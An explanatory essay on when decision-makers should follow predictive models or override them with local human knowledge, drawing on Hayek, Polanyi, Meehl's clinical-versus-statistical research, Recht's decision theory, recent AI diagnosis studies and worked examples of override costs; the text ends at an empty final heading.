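# When decision-makers should defer to models and when to local human knowledge

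## What can a person on the spot know that a model does not?

Shops, hospitals, banks and courts make many routine decisions with the help of models. A model here is any explicit procedure that turns recorded data into a prediction or a recommendation, from a one-page scoring table to an AI system. Models often predict better than the people who use them, but those people sometimes know a relevant fact that was not in the model's data. Somebody then has to decide whether to follow the model or the person. Psychologists were already arguing about this in the 1950s, and economists, political theorists and researchers in business operations have also studied it.

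Suppose a car-parts retailer's stock-control system recommends dropping a brake part that has sold badly for a year. The brake buyer wants to keep it because a supplier has just told her on the phone that a large chain of garages is about to start fitting it, so demand should rise within weeks. The system's data includes the sales history of every part in every branch but nothing about the call, while the buyer has only a rough memory of some of the sales.

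If she keeps the part, that is an override, a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. Many firms permit overrides by design. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, contrasts decision support systems, in which an algorithm recommends and a person may choose otherwise, with algorithms that act unsupervised. Unsupervised pricing algorithms once priced a textbook at $23 million and, on another occasion, thousands of products at a penny each. Firms also permit overrides because managers "might possess private information", according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), which tested that belief at a car-parts retailer.

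Private information is any fact relevant to the outcome that the person has and the model's inputs lack. The phone call counts, but long experience does not if the buyer has only spent twenty years looking at sales figures that the model also has. Private information can also mislead. The supplier has brake parts to sell and might predict rising demand regardless of what the garages were planning.

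### Collecting facts and combining them

The buyer claims that she knows a fact and that she can weigh it correctly against everything else that affects sales. Knowing the fact does not mean she can weigh it correctly.

Psychologists distinguish two ways of weighing information to make a prediction. Mechanical prediction uses a fixed rule, so the same data always give the same answer. People call it actuarial or statistical when the rule comes from past frequencies. Clinical judgement is prediction that an expert makes informally, in their head. The term comes from clinical psychology, but it also applies to the judgements of buyers and loan officers.

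When a fixed rule and an expert work from the same facts, the rule usually predicts at least as well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed research on cases where the inputs and outcome are numerical, such as predicting a graduate student's grades, and found that a properly weighted sum of the inputs beats clinical intuition. Experts are good at choosing which inputs to consider and knowing whether a higher value of each is favourable, but they are much worse at combining them.

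That suggests a use for the phone call which is neither ignoring it nor letting it settle the matter. A simple sales forecast might look like this:

forecast = a + b × (last quarter's sales) + c × (cars on the road that take the part) + d × (tip)

Here "tip" is 1 if a supplier has predicted a rise and 0 if not, and a, b, c and d are numbers fitted to past results. If earlier tips preceded an average rise of 30 units a month, other things being equal, then d is 30, however excited the supplier sounded. The buyer collects the inputs, which the formula then combines. Inputs can be impressions as well as hard facts. Some of the early equations that outperformed psychiatrists used the psychiatrists' own vague impressions of their patients.

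The catch is that somebody must have kept a record of earlier tips and what came of them. Usually nobody has.

### Why the fact is missing

A model may lack a fact because nobody recorded it, it is too recent, events of its kind are too rare for the model to learn from, or the person who knows it cannot put it into words. These gaps need different remedies, and collecting more data is the right one less often than one might think.

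Nobody recorded the phone call, so ten more years of sales figures would not include what the supplier said. The model needs a new variable, and sometimes adding a box to a form is enough to provide one. A capable AI system with access to the firm's emails and call transcripts could pick up a good deal without a form. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives the digitising of archives and operational records as one way AI carries knowledge away from where it arose. But a more capable system would not make people more willing to share what they know. The supplier may have spoken in confidence, and the buyer may have little reason to record the news if her standing in the firm depends on knowing such things first.

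A person on the spot may know about events too recent to be in the model's data. If the garage chain signed its contract this morning and the system updates on Sundays, the solution, at least on the surface, is to update the system more often. Adding older data doesn't help, and it can do harm if the contract has changed what the old figures mean, because the model's predictions will then follow the old pattern more closely. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig generally expect AI to favour central control, but they accept that local decisions may have the advantage in turbulent periods for this reason.

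A model may have the relevant fact about a rare event and still be unable to use it, because it has seen too few similar cases. An event that happens once in 10,000 product-months appears about ten times in 100,000 records, which is too few for reliable estimates. Pooling data across firms helps, but slowly. Greater capability should help more, because a system with broad general knowledge could work out that orders will rise when a garage chain changes its brake supplier, even if it has never seen a case of this. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig wrote in September 2025 that language models still struggled with rarely mentioned facts and that people were still better at rare diagnoses, but they expected that advantage to shrink. A buyer will not necessarily judge rare events better than a model, since the buyer has also seen very few of them and probably remembers the dramatic ones.

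Tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words, is the kind most often described as beyond any machine. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known description of it in *The Tacit Dimension*, writing that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with a cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to say how, and who may even have a wrong theory of it. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. We attend to a whole, such as the ride or a face, by relying on many particulars. We cannot rely on those particulars and attend to them at the same moment, so a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. In Polanyi's account, medical diagnosis works the same way, because a textbook's list of symptoms is useless to students until they have learned at the bedside what the symptoms look like in a patient.

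Polanyi also drew on laboratory evidence. Experimenters flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects learned to anticipate the shock correctly, but they named the wrong syllables when questioned. So a person can have real knowledge and give a false account of it. A manager who lets the buyer override the model only when she can explain herself may therefore block sound decisions. But the buyer may also have trouble telling a sound hunch from a prejudice, because the two can feel identical.

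Polanyi's argument is about what people can put into words, but a modern model can learn from examples instead. In one of Polanyi's own illustrations, the British police of the time assembled likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, and the results were only one clue among others because witnesses could not break a face down into parts. Face-recognition systems learn from photographs, without anyone listing the features, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count vision among the fields where machines now match or exceed people. A model still cannot learn from what no instrument records. If the buyer trusts the supplier because of how he sounded on a call, a recording might give a model the same signal, but there is no recording if she trusts him because of how he behaved at lunch.

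### Hayek's man on the spot

The classic argument for giving such knowledge authority comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning by challenging the assumption that a planner could have all the relevant facts to begin with. He granted that a body of well-chosen experts might be trusted with scientific knowledge. But people also have "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that a machine is standing idle, that a worker has a skill nobody is using, or that a tramp steamer is about to sail half empty. In his view, almost everyone has some of this knowledge, and it is as useful to society as knowing a better technique.

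Hayek thought the centre could never have this local knowledge because statistics lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and those details may matter for a given decision. A stock-control system loses such details when it files two different brake parts under one code. Hayek also argued that if conditions stayed the same, a plan drawn up once would serve for years. Because they change, somebody close by has to adjust, "by B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver."

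Hayek also argues that the man on the spot needs more than close knowledge of his own surroundings, because distant events bear on what he should do. When tin becomes scarce, its users need to economise, and they can learn this from the price, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared. A sales forecast does a similar job for the buyer by compressing thousands of transactions she never saw into one number. But a price moves when anyone with private information acts on it by buying or selling, whereas a forecast moves only if the information gets into the data.

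Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put Hayek's argument into mathematical form in order to ask what AI does to it. They imagine a headquarters and two local managers, say of cafés, who must decide how much effort to put into learning the neighbourhood's tastes. While that knowledge stays in the managers' heads, the firm as a whole does better if the managers own the cafés, because ownership rewards them for learning. Now let AI turn the knowledge into something headquarters can hold. Write λ for the factor by which running the cafés jointly multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α for the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could earn without headquarters. Central ownership then does better whenever

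λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could earn a fifth of the return alone, coordination that raised returns by more than 60 per cent would be enough to favour centralisation. This result concerns ownership and incentives, not forecasting, and it assumes that the knowledge becomes transferable, which is the point in dispute. Firms began acting on the idea long before today's AI. In the 1980s, a headquarters system at Mrs. Fields Cookies set when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out samples. That is decent evidence that a centre can schedule baking, which mostly requires knowing customer traffic, but weaker evidence about brake parts and phone calls.

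Local knowledge takes effort to acquire, a point Hayek left in the background. Acemoglu et al. (2026) distinguish AI that complements human learning from AI that substitutes for it. Better AI of the second kind discourages people from learning, because it gives them most of what they need without effort. For example, a buyer who expects to follow the system whatever suppliers say will eventually stop calling them.

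### Scott's forest, and an objection

The political scientist James Scott applied a similar argument from economics to the history of states. His *Seeing Like a State* (1998) uses the Greek word *mētis* for practical know-how that is hard to reduce to simple rules. The book opens with German forestry in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. As DeLong's *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999) retells it, foresters replaced mixed woodland with orderly stands of Norway spruce and Scotch pine, and cleared the underbrush so that lumberjacks could move about. For about a century the owners grew rich. But the clearing had driven out birds, insects and mammals, and without them and the rotting wood the soil lost its supply of nutrients. Storms knocked over trees of the same age, and pests that favoured one species spread with no other species to slow them. Because the damage took so long to appear,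 anyone who tracked timber revenue would have seen decades of results suggesting that the method worked.

Scott also saw a use for official simplifications. In a later essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), he compares local and official ways of naming people and places. Both can be exact, but local names serve people who already know the area, while official names serve outsiders who have to find their way in many areas. Similarly, a stock-control system can compare every branch because it describes them all in the same terms.

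DeLong, an economist, admired the book but thought that it owed far more to Hayek than Scott admitted, and he warned against romanticising local knowledge. In England, systematic experiment during the agricultural revolution had produced a sophisticated understanding of crop rotation and soil. That comparison suggests that the German foresters went wrong because their theory of forests was poor, and that they needed better study at least as much as deference to villagers. Scott also chose his cases because they had failed, so they can show that ignoring local knowledge is dangerous but not how often local people are right. He conceded that some know-how deserves to disappear, since few people miss lighting fires with flint once they have matches. Modern work also produces know-how. DeLong finds it in airline pilots and supermarket cashiers, and the buyer's sense of which suppliers exaggerate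 is another example. *Beyond "the State" and Failed Schemes* (2005), an article in *American Anthropologist*, disputes the picture of an all-seeing state "up there" and local people outside its reach, pointing out that reformers, scientists and charities also try to govern.

### Accuracy, the single case and the right to decide

Arguments about cases like the brake part often confuse three questions: who is more accurate on average, who is right in this case, and who is entitled to decide. Suppose that over 100 such decisions the system is right 80 times and the buyer 70 times, including 60 times when both are right. Always following the system is better than always following the buyer, but the buyer is right in 10 of the 30 cases where they disagree. Someone who could identify those 10 cases in advance, and followed the system in the rest, would make 90 good decisions. Whether the brake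 part is one of the 10 depends on what the supplier knew and why he rang, not on the averages.

Having the right to make a decision is different from knowing something the model does not. The owner may have put the buyer in charge of the range and may hold her responsible for the losses. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that people may still want a human judge to pass sentence, or a human pilot in the critical phases of a flight, even where a machine would do as well, and that licensing rules can require one. So the buyer may be entitled to keep the brake part and still be wrong about the demand.

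## Who predicts better when both have the same facts?

Without the supplier's phone call, the brake buyer and the stock-control system would be predicting from the same sales history. Researchers have compared experts with formulas on shared data for about a century, and the formulas have usually predicted at least as well.

### Parole, college grades and electroshock

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of men on parole from Illinois prisons. He checked 21 facts about each man, such as the type of offence, his age and whether he had ever held a job, and gave him one point for each favourable fact. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did. Burgess also compared the scores with the forecasts of prison psychiatrists,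 who had access to all 21 facts.

Later accounts disagree about several of the numbers. Recht reports 1,000 men and two psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report 3,000 men, a thousand from each of three prisons, and three psychiatrists, and they trace the smaller sample to an error in Meehl's own earlier book. Recht and that book both report that the psychiatrists were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time when they predicted success, and 30 and 51 per cent of the time when they predicted failure. For the score, Recht gives 86 per cent on successes and 51 on failures, while the passage from Meehl's book that Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* gives 76 and 69. Different cut-offs on the score might explain the gap,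 since a stricter standard for predicting success makes those predictions more often right and predictions of failure less often right. On either set of figures the score did well for something so crude, and it had to classify every man, whereas the psychiatrists could leave out those they marked as doubtful.

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl found between 16 and 20 comparisons of the two methods, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the clinician or better. The exception later turned out to rest on a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. Meehl did not think these comparisons could support a sweeping law, because nearly every study was about predicting success in training, a return to crime or recovery from psychosis.

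In many of these comparisons, the experts had more information than the formula. Sarbin had a clerk predict the grades of 162 Minnesota freshmen with an equation that used only high-school rank and an aptitude score. The university's counsellors had both numbers, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Among women, the counsellors' forecasts correlated with actual grades at 0.69 and the clerk's at 0.70, where 1 would be perfect and 0 worthless. Among men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45. In his book, Meehl treated the two methods as equal, while Grove and Meehl later called the men's gap significant. With only 73 men, Meehl's earlier reading seems safer, but the extra tests and the interview plainly did very little to improve the counsellors' forecasts.

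Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia found a much wider gap. Its scale combined 30 ratings from patients' histories and psychiatric examinations, using weights that were chosen by judgement. Some of the ratings were impressionistic, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. From the figures Grove and Meehl reprint, the scale predicted the right outcome category for about 81 per cent of 343 patients, and the psychiatric staff did so for about 45 per cent. Hospital staff also judged the outcomes, which probably made their own forecasts look more accurate.

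At Harvard in 1936, one of three members of the freshman dean's office predicted grades more accurately than an equation did, though with 100 students the difference could easily have been luck.

### Counting the wins

The largest count of such comparisons is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues that pooled the results of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Grove and Meehl, summarising it before publication, reported that formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the two tied in 64. Recht's percentages for the published version are 46 for formulas, 48 for ties and just under 6 for experts, which would mean that one study had moved from the formulas' wins to the ties. Grove and colleagues give ranges because the answer depends on the analysis. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies,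 and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. An older tally, still repeated, found formulas better in about three-fifths of comparisons, but Grove and Meehl regard the meta-analysis as having replaced it.

The average advantage was about 10 per cent in accuracy. Accounts differ on how large a difference had to be to count as a win. Grove and Meehl give the example of 60 per cent correct against 50, while Recht puts the threshold at about five points.

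In most of the 136 studies, the expert had all the information the formula had and more, and in none did the formula have more. The extra information did not obviously help. Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview, which counts against the idea that meeting a person gives the expert an edge. A likely explanation is that people give interviews too much weight because they are vivid. Experience and years of training also made little difference to how experts fared against formulas.

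The eight studies in which experts predicted better had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field in which clinicians could usefully specialise, but found none. They suspected that the eight results were due to chance and, in part, to the experts having additional information.

Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second meta-analysis in 2006, covering predictions by mental health practitioners. Recht reports that in the 48 comparisons that met their strictest standards, 52 per cent favoured the statistical method, 38 per cent were about even and 10 per cent favoured the clinician. The gain in accuracy was about 13 per cent. Across both reviews, formulas were more accurate in roughly half of the comparisons and less accurate in between a twentieth and a sixth.

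When a formula and an expert predict equally well, the choice between them depends partly on cost. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. By that estimate, a tie is a reason to use the formula, though not a reason to think the expert incompetent. Experts compare more favourably in medical diagnosis. In the few studies that compare simple diagnostic rules with doctors' judgement, the rules are rarely superior, and much of the difference comes from where each draws the line between ill and well. A rule that misses fewer sick patients will usually flag more healthy people as ill, and which error is worse depends on the disease.

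### Why the formula wins

Dawes, Faust and Meehl give the standard explanation for why formulas tend to predict better in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (*Science*, 1989). A formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while an expert's answer shifts with tiredness, the last few cases, and even the order of the papers in the file. A formula's weights can also be based on the outcomes of earlier cases, so a fact that predicts nothing gets a weight near zero, however striking it looks.

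Experts rarely get the feedback they would need to correct how much weight they give each fact. A parole board may never hear what became of the men it released, and it cannot learn how the men it kept inside would have behaved. A formula built from the board's records also lacks this second kind of information. A psychiatrist sees mostly ill people, and may come to treat a trait as a symptom without noticing how many healthy people have it.

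One study in Meehl's book separates collecting facts from combining them more clearly than most. Skilled readers of social-work interviews rated several fairly complex factors in each case. A crude formula that combined their ratings produced predictions that correlated at 0.52 with clients' later progress in a new sample of 47. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, they did no better than chance and did not agree with one another. Their ratings contained enough information for a useful forecast, but they could not make one themselves.

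If inconsistency causes much of the error in human judgment, removing it should help even when nobody knows the outcomes. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested this using the judgments of 29 clinicians, who had classified 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their personality-test profiles. For each clinician, he fitted a linear formula, a weighted sum of the test scores, to the clinician's own answers, without using the correct diagnoses. On average, the formulas still diagnosed slightly better than the clinicians, because each formula applied its clinician's habits consistently.

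In the paper on improper linear models, Dawes kept the direction of each input, so that higher grades always counted in an applicant's favour, but set the size of the weights at random or made them all equal. The table gives the correlation of each method with the true outcome.

| Outcome | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
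| Graduate students' grades, Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights beat the judges in every row. When inputs tend to rise and fall together, as test scores and grades do, most sensible weightings rank people in much the same order, so applying some weights consistently matters more than getting them exactly right. With few past cases, equal weights can even beat weights fitted to outcomes, because the fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. For the Oregon ratings, fitted weights reached only 0.38 on new cases, but for the 861 patients they reached 0.46 and comfortably beat equal weights. Grove and Meehl report that weighted formulas did best across their whole meta-analysis.

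Even without a perfect forecasting system, a retailer with few records could ask its brake buyer which facts matter and whether each should raise or lower the forecast, then put the facts on a common scale and add them up. The sum would probably forecast better than she does from the same facts, but it would include any mistake she makes about direction.

### Recht's derivation

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist, argues that nobody should find the formula's record surprising, because a short piece of decision theory predicts it.

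Sort the cases into groups whose recorded data, x, are identical. In the parole study, one group might be first offenders over 40 who had held a job. Nothing in the data distinguishes the members of a group, so they all get the same forecast, p. Let q be the share of the group for whom the outcome happens. Let S(p, 1) be the score for forecasting p when it happens, and S(p, 0) the score when it does not. The group's average score is then

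q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

The forecaster's overall result is the average of these group scores, weighted by group size. The expression no longer includes individuals, only q, so under any scoring rule the best forecast for a group depends only on how often the outcome happens in that group, which is a statistic.

With the Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, the best p turns out to be q itself. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The group's average becomes

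q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

No forecaster using only x can change the first term on the right. The second is zero when p equals q and grows with the distance between them.

Suppose q is 0.3 for a group of parolees, meaning that three in ten reoffend. Someone who always forecasts 0.3 has a mean squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An expert who forecasts 0.1 for half the men and 0.5 for the rest, in effect at random, still averages 0.3, but each forecast is off by 0.2, which adds 0.04 and raises the error to 0.25. Random variation also makes yes-or-no predictions less accurate. Predicting that no one in this group will reoffend is right 70 per cent of the time, while predicting that a random three in ten will reoffend is right only 58 per cent of the time.

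The proof depends on the words "at random." If one in ten of the men who got 0.1 reoffended, and half of the others did, the expert would score 0.17 and beat the formula. But that expert must be using something that is not in x, and the proof covers only comparisons where both have the same information.

It also describes a perfect formula, one that uses the true value of q. A real formula has to estimate q from earlier cases, and the groups of cases with the same facts soon become too small for that. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts allow more than two million combinations, for 3,000 men at most. Adding up the favourable facts reduces the two million groups to 22, but it treats two men with the same total as alike even if they share hardly any of the same facts. Every practical formula simplifies in some such way, and one that simplifies badly can predict worse than a good expert. Recht himself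 warns that formulas can have too few inputs, too many, or useless ones, and that missing data remain a serious problem.

### Is the contest rigged?

The derivation needs a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, a score that averages over many cases, and a future that resembles the past. Formulas become outdated when this last condition fails. Recht objects that accepting these conditions nearly settles the result in advance. He calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that once people agree on how to score decisions, the best way to decide follows mechanically, and the best way to maximise an average is a statistical rule.

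The complaint is part of an older dispute. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who denied in 1942 that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of reoffending just because 80 per cent of such delinquents do. Allport thought each delinquent was certain either to reoffend or not to, and that someone who knew all the causes in his life could say which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to such arguments in 1952. If every patient were truly unique, he said, doctors could not learn from earlier patients either, and they plainly do, even if only from two or three cases.

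Grove and Meehl illustrate the same point with a doctor who recommends a risky operation. The patient asks how often it works and how many people die of it, and the doctor replies that percentages are irrelevant because the patient is an individual. Few patients would accept that answer. The doctor does not know which outcome this patient will have, and until somebody does, the frequencies are the best guide available.

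Meehl replied that claims to special skill can also be tested by counting, so "always the actuary will have the final word." He accepted that a clinician may notice an oddity, such as a broken leg, that no table contains. But when clinicians say that a case is different, or that they feel surer this time, one can check how often they were right when they said so before.

That seems right about prediction, though "rigged" is a little too strong. The proof shows that an expert with the same data can't beat a perfect formula, but the expert could still match it, and in about half of the studies experts did match the formula. The proof also doesn't explain why experts lost so many of the other studies, often to formulas that were far from perfect, such as a count of favourable facts. In most of the studies, the experts also had extra information, which could have let them win if they had used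 it well.

Recht's argument about the choice of what to score is stronger. The parole score measured whether men broke the terms of their release, but not what freedom was worth to them or their children. A judge or family doctor may weigh such benefits, which the data don't record, and may score worse as a result. Recht adds that people affected by a decision care more about its effect on them than about the average. Showing that the psychiatrist forecasts reoffending badly doesn't establish that a parole board should care only about reoffending.

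### How far AI has widened the terms

Meehl thought open-ended questions would stay with the clinician, and in 1986 he noted that computers could still barely recognise printed characters. Today's models read doctors' notes and X-rays and answer in sentences, so the conditions "machine-readable data" and "a small set of outcomes" exclude much less than they used to.

Researchers have tested this most directly in diagnosis. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared a language model with attending physicians on 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model worked from the electronic records and the limited information that the physicians had at the time. Other physicians then rated the diagnoses without knowing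 which were the model's. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that at triage, when a patient has only just arrived, the model was right or nearly right in 67.1 per cent of cases, against 50.0 to 55.3 per cent for the physicians. The gap was widest when the least information was available, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the model's advantage came from processing long records. The comparison used only text, so it did not measure what a physician gains from looking at the patient.

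Models can also produce good explanations of their diagnoses. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes difficult cases together with an expert's reasoning about them. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five internists compared such discussions with ones by an AI system called CaBot. They identified which was which in only 26 per cent of trials, worse than chance, and rated CaBot's higher on all four measures of quality. These ratings measure the quality of the write-up, not how often the diagnosis was correct. In October 2026 Microsoft announced a system that simulates a panel of clinicians. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, and Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis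 test* (2026) puts its success rate at 83 per cent. Those cases were simulated, and hard cases are not representative of what a general physician usually sees.

Burgess knew which men had gone back to crime, but many of these studies define a right answer differently. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a comparison on 150 primary-care cases, scored each diagnosis by its agreement with a reference answer written for the case. A system can score well by reasoning like the people who write such cases, which is probably close to being right but not quite the same.

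The findings from seventy years of research on formulas should not all be assumed to hold for language models, however. Formulas predicted better than people largely because they were consistent, and a language model may not be. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) gave experts and models the same disability assessments and asked them to rate how well a person functioned and decide whether to grant a particular benefit. The study found no statistically significant relationship between the two answers among either the experts or the models, although one would expect the answers to be related.

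A language model may also have no good estimate of q, because it may not have been fitted to outcomes in the population at hand. In *Edustories* (2026), teaching experts and language models read the same written descriptions of real classroom problems and predicted whether the teacher's response had worked in the short term, in the long term or not at all. The experts mostly did better, with accuracy from 0.573 to 0.642, compared with 0.457 to 0.580 for the models. The best model tested, Qwen-3-30B, is small by current standards, and a stronger one might close the gap.

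*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a language model can contribute to such a task before it has seen any local data. The model's "equivalent sample size" is the number of records an ordinary statistical model must be trained on to predict as well as the language model does. If the figure for brake-part sales were 200, a retailer with 5,000 good records would do better to fit its own statistical model. In an American household survey, the figure was large for some economic variables and much smaller for others. General knowledge can therefore replace local records on some questions but hardly at all on others, and testing is needed to find out which.

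An AI system also does less well when it has to gather the facts itself. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, 8 psychiatric experts and 14 trainees in simulated consultations, where they had to interview the patient to find out what was wrong. On objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37. The best models matched or exceeded the experts in diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment, but the experts were better at interviewing.

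## When does an extra fact justify overruling the model?

A professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, so a formula based on his past Fridays predicts that he will go this week. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows that will rightly put his chance of going close to zero. The example is Meehl's, though Recht tells it about a Professor Glotz. Researchers now use "broken-leg case" for any case in which a rare fact, absent from the model's inputs, makes its prediction plainly wrong.

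Meehl agreed that an expert should overrule the formula in such a case, but he doubted that many cases were like it. His 1957 article *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* explains why a broken leg is such a safe reason to do so. It is an objective fact that anyone can check. Experience with a vast number of broken legs shows that they almost always stop people from getting about. This holds regardless of sex or occupation, so nothing else about the man is likely to reverse it. Predicting that he will miss the film also requires no disputed theory of personality. Meehl thought clinicians should use their heads when a reason is as clear as that, and otherwise "very, very seldom".

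By these standards, the brake buyer's phone call is a middling reason to overrule the model. She knows the supplier rang, but she has only his word that the garages will fit the part. Large new customers usually raise sales, though the size of the rise depends on how many old parts they still have to use up. If she had seen the signed contract, hers would be much closer to a broken-leg case.

### Counting the claimed exceptions

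Meehl's test is to count how often claimed exceptions to the model turn out to be right. A manager who once saved a big account by ignoring the model will talk about it for years, but that case shows only that overruling the model can work. Meehl's count also includes the accounts the manager lost by overruling it.

In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. Anyone who looks closely at a case will find something unusual about it, but most unusual details don't affect the outcome.

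Suppose a software firm has 1,000 customers whose contracts are about to end. Of these, 950 are ordinary customers, and 90 per cent of them will renew. The other 50 have a problem, such as a new finance director who prefers a rival product, and only 10 per cent of them will renew. Nothing in the model's data separates the two groups, so the model predicts that all 1,000 will renew. That prediction is correct for 855 of the ordinary customers and 5 of the others, or 860 in all.

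An account manager who talks to the customers spots 40 of the 50 with hidden problems and predicts that they will leave. He is right about 36 of them, whereas the model would have been right about only 4, so the total number of correct predictions rises by 32. But if he also raises false alarms about 2 per cent of the ordinary customers, he wrongly flags 19, of whom about 17 renew and 2 leave. That loses about 15 correct predictions and brings the total to about 877, which is still above the model's 860. If he raises false alarms about 10 per cent, he wrongly flags 95, and the total falls to 816.

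He breaks even at 40 false alarms, about 4 per cent of the ordinary customers. Because ordinary customers are so common, a manager who catches four-fifths of the real problems and judges 96 per cent of the ordinary customers correctly adds almost nothing to a model that predicts renewal for everyone. If only 10 customers in 1,000 had a hidden problem and he spotted 8, he would have to keep false alarms below 1 per cent of the ordinary customers to break even.

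Each override changes one prediction from "renew" to "leave". This adds one correct prediction if the customer leaves and removes one if the customer renews. Overruling the model therefore increases the total only if more than half of the overrides are right. With these renewal rates, more than half of the alarms must be real. If customers with a hidden problem renewed 30 per cent of the time instead of 10, more than two-thirds of the alarms would have to be real.

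### When one mistake costs more than the other

All this counts every mistake equally, which firms rarely do. Let a needless alarm cost C and a missed loss cost L. Acting on an alarm then pays when the chance that the customer will leave is higher than

C / (C + L).

The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally serious. If a missed loss is four times as serious as a needless alarm, the threshold falls to 0.2, and only one in eight alarms has to be real. If a needless alarm is four times as serious as a missed loss, the threshold rises to 0.8, and seven in eight have to be real. The table gives the less serious mistake a weight of 1 and the more serious one a weight of 4.

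| Manager's false alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Correct predictions | Cost when a missed loss is dearer | Cost when a needless alarm is dearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | – | 860 | 560 | 140 |
| 2% of ordinary customers | 68% | 877 | 430 | 187 |
| 10% of ordinary customers | 30% | 816 | 468 | 453 |

If an alarm leads only to a friendly phone call, even the jumpy manager saves the firm money, although his predictions are less accurate than the model's. Even the careful manager, whose predictions are more accurate than the model's, loses money if the firm responds to each alarm with a steep discount. Once a missed loss costs more than about nine times as much as a phone call, the firm should call everybody, so the manager's skill no longer matters.

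### Seven sets of diagnoses

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn Meehl's test into a theorem about complementarity, meaning that a person and a model together do better than either alone. They assume that the person and the model each answer yes or no, that the final decision follows them whenever they agree, and that the model is the more accurate of the two. The combination then beats both exactly when more than half of the overrides are right, because the final decisions differ from the model's only where the person overrides it. If the combination beats the model, it also beats the person, who is less accurate than the model.

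They then looked at seven sets of medical data in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the diagnosis of a real or simulated AI system, and gave a final answer. The last column of the table uses the resulting counts to show how often the doctors were right when they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
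| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

The doctors with AI beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone in exactly the three sets where most overrides were right. Some doctors also changed an answer that they and the AI had agreed on, a case the theorem leaves out, but the pattern still held.

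Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes doctors less willing to correct it. But their own counts fit the warning of Dawes, Faust and Meehl much better, because the doctors in those four sets look more stubborn than meek. In the 2,016 cases where the AI was right and the doctor was wrong, the doctor kept the wrong answer 1,339 times. The doctors gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one only 169 times.

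### How far to move a forecast

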